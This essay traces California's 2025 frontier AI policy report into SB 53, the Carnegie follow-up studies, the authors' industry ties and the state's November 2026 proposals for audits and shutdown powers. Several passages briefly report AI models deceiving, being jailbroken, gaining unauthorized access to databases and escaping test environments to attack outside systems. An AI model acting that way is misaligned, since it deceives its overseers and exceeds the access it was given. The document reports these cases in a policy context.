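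The article suggests three ideas beyond the report's eight principles. The first is to strengthen defenses that work whether or not AI is involved, for example by focusing on the companies that sell biological materials as well as on the AI systems that might help design a weapon. The second is for governments to help divided experts reach a consensus, perhaps through a body like the UN's climate panel. The third is to adopt "if-then" protocols, which set out in advance how a government will respond if certain evidence appears. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive could still agree on what to do if it does.

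The paper leaves if-then protocols to future work, even though they address the main gap in evidence-generating policy. Disclosure and incident reports can help a government learn about a risk, but they don't establish how much evidence is enough to act. Without some agreement on that threshold, a company can keep asking for more studies before the government acts.

HAI and Carnegie both publicized the article, but neither presented it as a sequel to the California report. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) is an interview with Bommasani, whom it identifies as the lead author and a senior research scholar at HAI. Its introduction names five of the Stanford authors and describes the others by institution. Carnegie posted only the authors' names and a two-sentence summary.

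### What SB 53 took from the report

The California Assembly's privacy committee heard SB 53 the day after the Bay Area Council event. Bennett (2025) told the committee's members in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* that the bill "seeks to implement the recommendations" of the report. Five of the findings at the start of the bill restate the report's principles almost word for word. They cover the balance of benefits and risks, incentives for companies, the case for disclosure, the tools for obtaining disclosure, and incident reporting.

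Wiener had agreed to further amendments before the hearing. Bennett introduces them as a way to adopt more of the report's advice, but in his detailed explanations he links only four of the six main changes to the report.

| Amendment | Explanation in the committee analysis |
|---|---|
| Developers disclose the capability levels that they treat as dangerous | The report quotes Google and OpenAI documents that use such levels |
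| The bill covers only companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue | The report doubts that compute is enough by itself |
| Developers disclose whether they can shut a model down | A weaker rule than SB 1047's, with no credit to the report |
| Developers report imminent threats within 24 hours | A comparison with a New York bill that had a shorter deadline than SB 53 |
| The attorney general publishes a yearly summary of incidents | The report argues for sharing incident data |
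| Developers undergo yearly outside audits from 2030 | The report recommends third-party evaluation |

Some of this followed only loosely from the report. The $100 million figure in the revenue test, for example, came from a proposal by Anthropic. The delay to 2030 had a basis in the Working Group's process, since commenters on the draft had warned that AI auditing was an immature field with few standards.

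SB 53 also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, preferably within the University of California. Bennett traces the idea to SB 1047. It did not come from the report, which leaves public computing outside its scope.

Newsom signed the bill in late September 2025. On 16 October, Carnegie published a guide to it, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025). According to the guide, the law states that it draws on the report's principles. A footnote discloses that Singer was a lead writer of the report and that the guide does not represent the Working Group's views.

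As Singer and Phillips-Robins explain, most of the law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, protect against them and respond to dangerous incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes and cyberattacks by AI, or an AI system that escapes control. The state does not dictate what the framework says, but the company must follow it, update it at least once a year, and publish and justify any change within 30 days.

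With each new frontier model, the company must also publish the results of its risk assessments and explain what part outside testers played. It must send the California Office of Emergency Services its assessments of the risks from models that only its own staff use. It must report serious incidents to the same office within 15 days, or immediately if lives are at risk. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

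The law follows the "trust" part of "trust but verify" fairly closely, but its verification is weaker because legislators removed the audit requirement before the final vote. The attorney general can still sue a company for a false statement, but no independent expert has to examine whether its safety measures work. Developers only have to disclose the role of any outside testers they choose to use. The report had argued that developers can't fully understand the risks of their own models, so disclosure alone can miss some of those risks.

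The thresholds are another weak point. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that the latest models from DeepSeek, the report's example of a small but influential developer, fall below the law's compute threshold, although U.S. government tests found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawmakers at least partly accepted the advice to keep thresholds adjustable. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must report every year on whether the definitions need updating.

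The law follows the report's advice to start incident reporting narrowly, and perhaps goes too far. A company has to report only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, or cases where a model's deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that earlier drafts set a lower threshold, and that the higher one saves companies work but may leave governments less able to prevent future harm. Because the law mostly covers incidents that have already caused harm, it will leave out many near misses, the kind of event aviation regulators learn from.

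The final whistleblower rules resemble Bullock and Arnold's proposal more than the report. Bullock and Arnold had objected to the report's passage about employees who report violations of company policy. Bennett quotes that passage and writes that the bill takes it into account. But the enacted law protects employees in safety roles who have reasonable cause to believe in a substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Legislators may have arrived at this wording independently, since such language is common in whistleblower law.

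### Carnegie's second report

Carnegie returned to SB 53 on 10 November 2026 with a much longer study, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). The study takes its title from the California report's slogan and credits the report with first outlining the approach. Singer was the lead writer. Six of the 13 authors, including Cuéllar and Klaus, did the work at Carnegie, and one, Nada Madkour, was at Berkeley. The five advisers included Dawn Song of Berkeley, Philip Zelikow of Stanford, and Elliott.

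The California report was about what a law should contain. Singer and colleagues discuss the decisions officials have to make once a law is in place, such as how detailed a company's safety framework should be and which incident reports an agency should read first. They argue that these early choices will affect how California manages AI risks for years, and that they matter elsewhere because SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

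They also note that by November 2026 models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The *Science* article had earlier put AI-enabled hacking among the risks with only partial evidence. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of developing better AI.

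The Carnegie study is the clearest institutional follow-up to the report. Most of its Carnegie authors were staff members, and it developed the original argument under Carnegie's name. Stanford's most relevant later work, the policy brief on incident reporting and the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, extended research that its authors had begun before the Working Group existed. Berkeley took part in the joint efforts through individuals: Chayes at the launch event, Chayes and three colleagues in *Science*, and Madkour and Song in the Carnegie study.

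### New jobs and ties to industry

Several people involved in this work have changed jobs, and Cuéllar's move matters most. On 15 January 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced that he would step down as its president in July. He planned to return to Stanford to run a scholarship program and a behavioral science research center. Six days later Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of the company's board and advises its leaders. Trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's announcement said he had co-led the Working Group "alongside Fei-Fei Li" and did not mention Chayes.

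In August 2026 Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work and relations with governments. In Anthropic's announcement, he argued that democracies must set the terms on which AI advances, and that there was "no more consequential place" for that work than the company. He kept a professorship at Stanford Law School and a senior fellowship at HAI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) chose Avril Haines, U.S. director of national intelligence from 2021 to 2025, to replace him. Her term began on 28 September.

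Cuéllar joined the trust seven months after the final version of the report and the company more than a year after it, so these jobs are weak evidence that the report was biased. Bias is a harder question for the second Carnegie study. Cuéllar finished his part of it while at Carnegie, but for about half of 2026 he was both Carnegie's president and an Anthropic trustee, so he probably spent some of those months helping to write advice on how California should regulate companies like Anthropic. The study's author list discloses that he now works at Anthropic and that Dean Ball, one of the study's advisers, has since joined OpenAI.

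Other co-authors had company ties when the report came out. The disclosures in the *Science* article list Cuéllar as a board member of Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, and Li as affiliated with her AI company, World Labs. Liang had ties to several companies, including Together AI. Both he and Song were connected to Virtue AI, which sells security tools for AI systems, and Song had founded Oasis Labs. These companies' interests differ. Rules that require outside testing, for example, could bring customers to a security company but add to a developer's costs. According to the same disclosures, Cuéllar, Carnegie's president, was also on HAI's advisory board within weeks of the report's release.

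Ties between AI companies and the people who study them had become a public controversy by the fall of 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the "MisAnthropic Statement", whose signatories accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to seek support while lobbying for self-serving regulation. Dan Hendrycks, a signatory who had been a guest at Carnegie's debate on SB 1047, wrote that several AI safety groups privately agreed but were afraid to sign, and that Anthropic had "almost, but not entirely, captured the ecosystem meant to hold it accountable".

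These critics were writing about Anthropic, not the Working Group, and outsiders can't check what the groups told Hendrycks in private. The worry still applies to a field where the same few experts advise governments and both evaluate companies and go to work for them. Disclosure helps, but a government that wants independent advice may also need to choose some advisers without those ties.

Not everyone left. Singer and Klaus were still at Carnegie in November 2026, and Li remained at Stanford.

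### California's proposals of November 2026

Newsom continued to cite the report after SB 53 became law. His executive order on AI and the workforce, dated 21 May 2026, called it a "first-in-the-nation report on sensible frontier AI guardrails" (Governor of California, 2026). The order credited a group of experts without naming them or their institutions. The report was an odd precedent for this order because it does not cover AI's effects on labor.

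By then California was moving toward stronger rules. The state enacted two laws on outside assessment in 2026, but neither forces a developer to undergo an audit (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). One creates a voluntary system of state-approved "independent verification organizations", and the other creates a registry of AI auditors. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both and to recommend further measures within two months.

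The agencies' proposals appeared on 18 November. The press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), lists three main proposals. The state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. It would expand incident reporting and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

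These measures go well beyond the report, and the power to order a shutdown goes beyond even SB 1047. To explain the new approach, Newsom's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems, as well as companies' efforts to automate AI research. This roughly follows the report's sequence of disclosure first and firmer rules as evidence builds up. It is less clear how much of the evidence came from SB 53's reporting rules.

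The California Government Operations Agency prepared the proposals in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts. The governor named four of these experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House official; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich, a professor at Stanford. None of them had written the 2025 report, and none came from Berkeley or Carnegie. Nelson had co-written the *Science* article, and the 2025 report quotes her work on why no single threshold suits every AI system.

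Carnegie may have had some indirect influence. Its second study dealt with several of the same problems, but it had come out only eight days earlier, which left little time to affect the proposals unless officials had seen a draft. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the study, had by then moved to the Office of Emergency Services.

The proposals would repair some of the weaknesses in SB 53. Independent oversight would become mandatory, restoring what legislators had cut in 2025. According to AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, the state also wants to cover companies that invest heavily in AI research even if they have little revenue (Governor of California, *What they are saying*, 2026). Charlie Bullock, co-author of the comments on whistleblowers, called the new document "excellent" and noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the independent verifiers. That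 decision matters because a verifier that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient.

Newsom won't be in office to carry this out. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature from January 2027 on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. He said in a statement published by the Governor of California that trust in AI had to come from "verification, not pinky promises". Hashim and colleagues think a law covering these areas could pass early that year. But new California laws usually take effect the following January, as Moses points out. A faster start would require a two-thirds vote or another route, such as the state budget or emergency powers.
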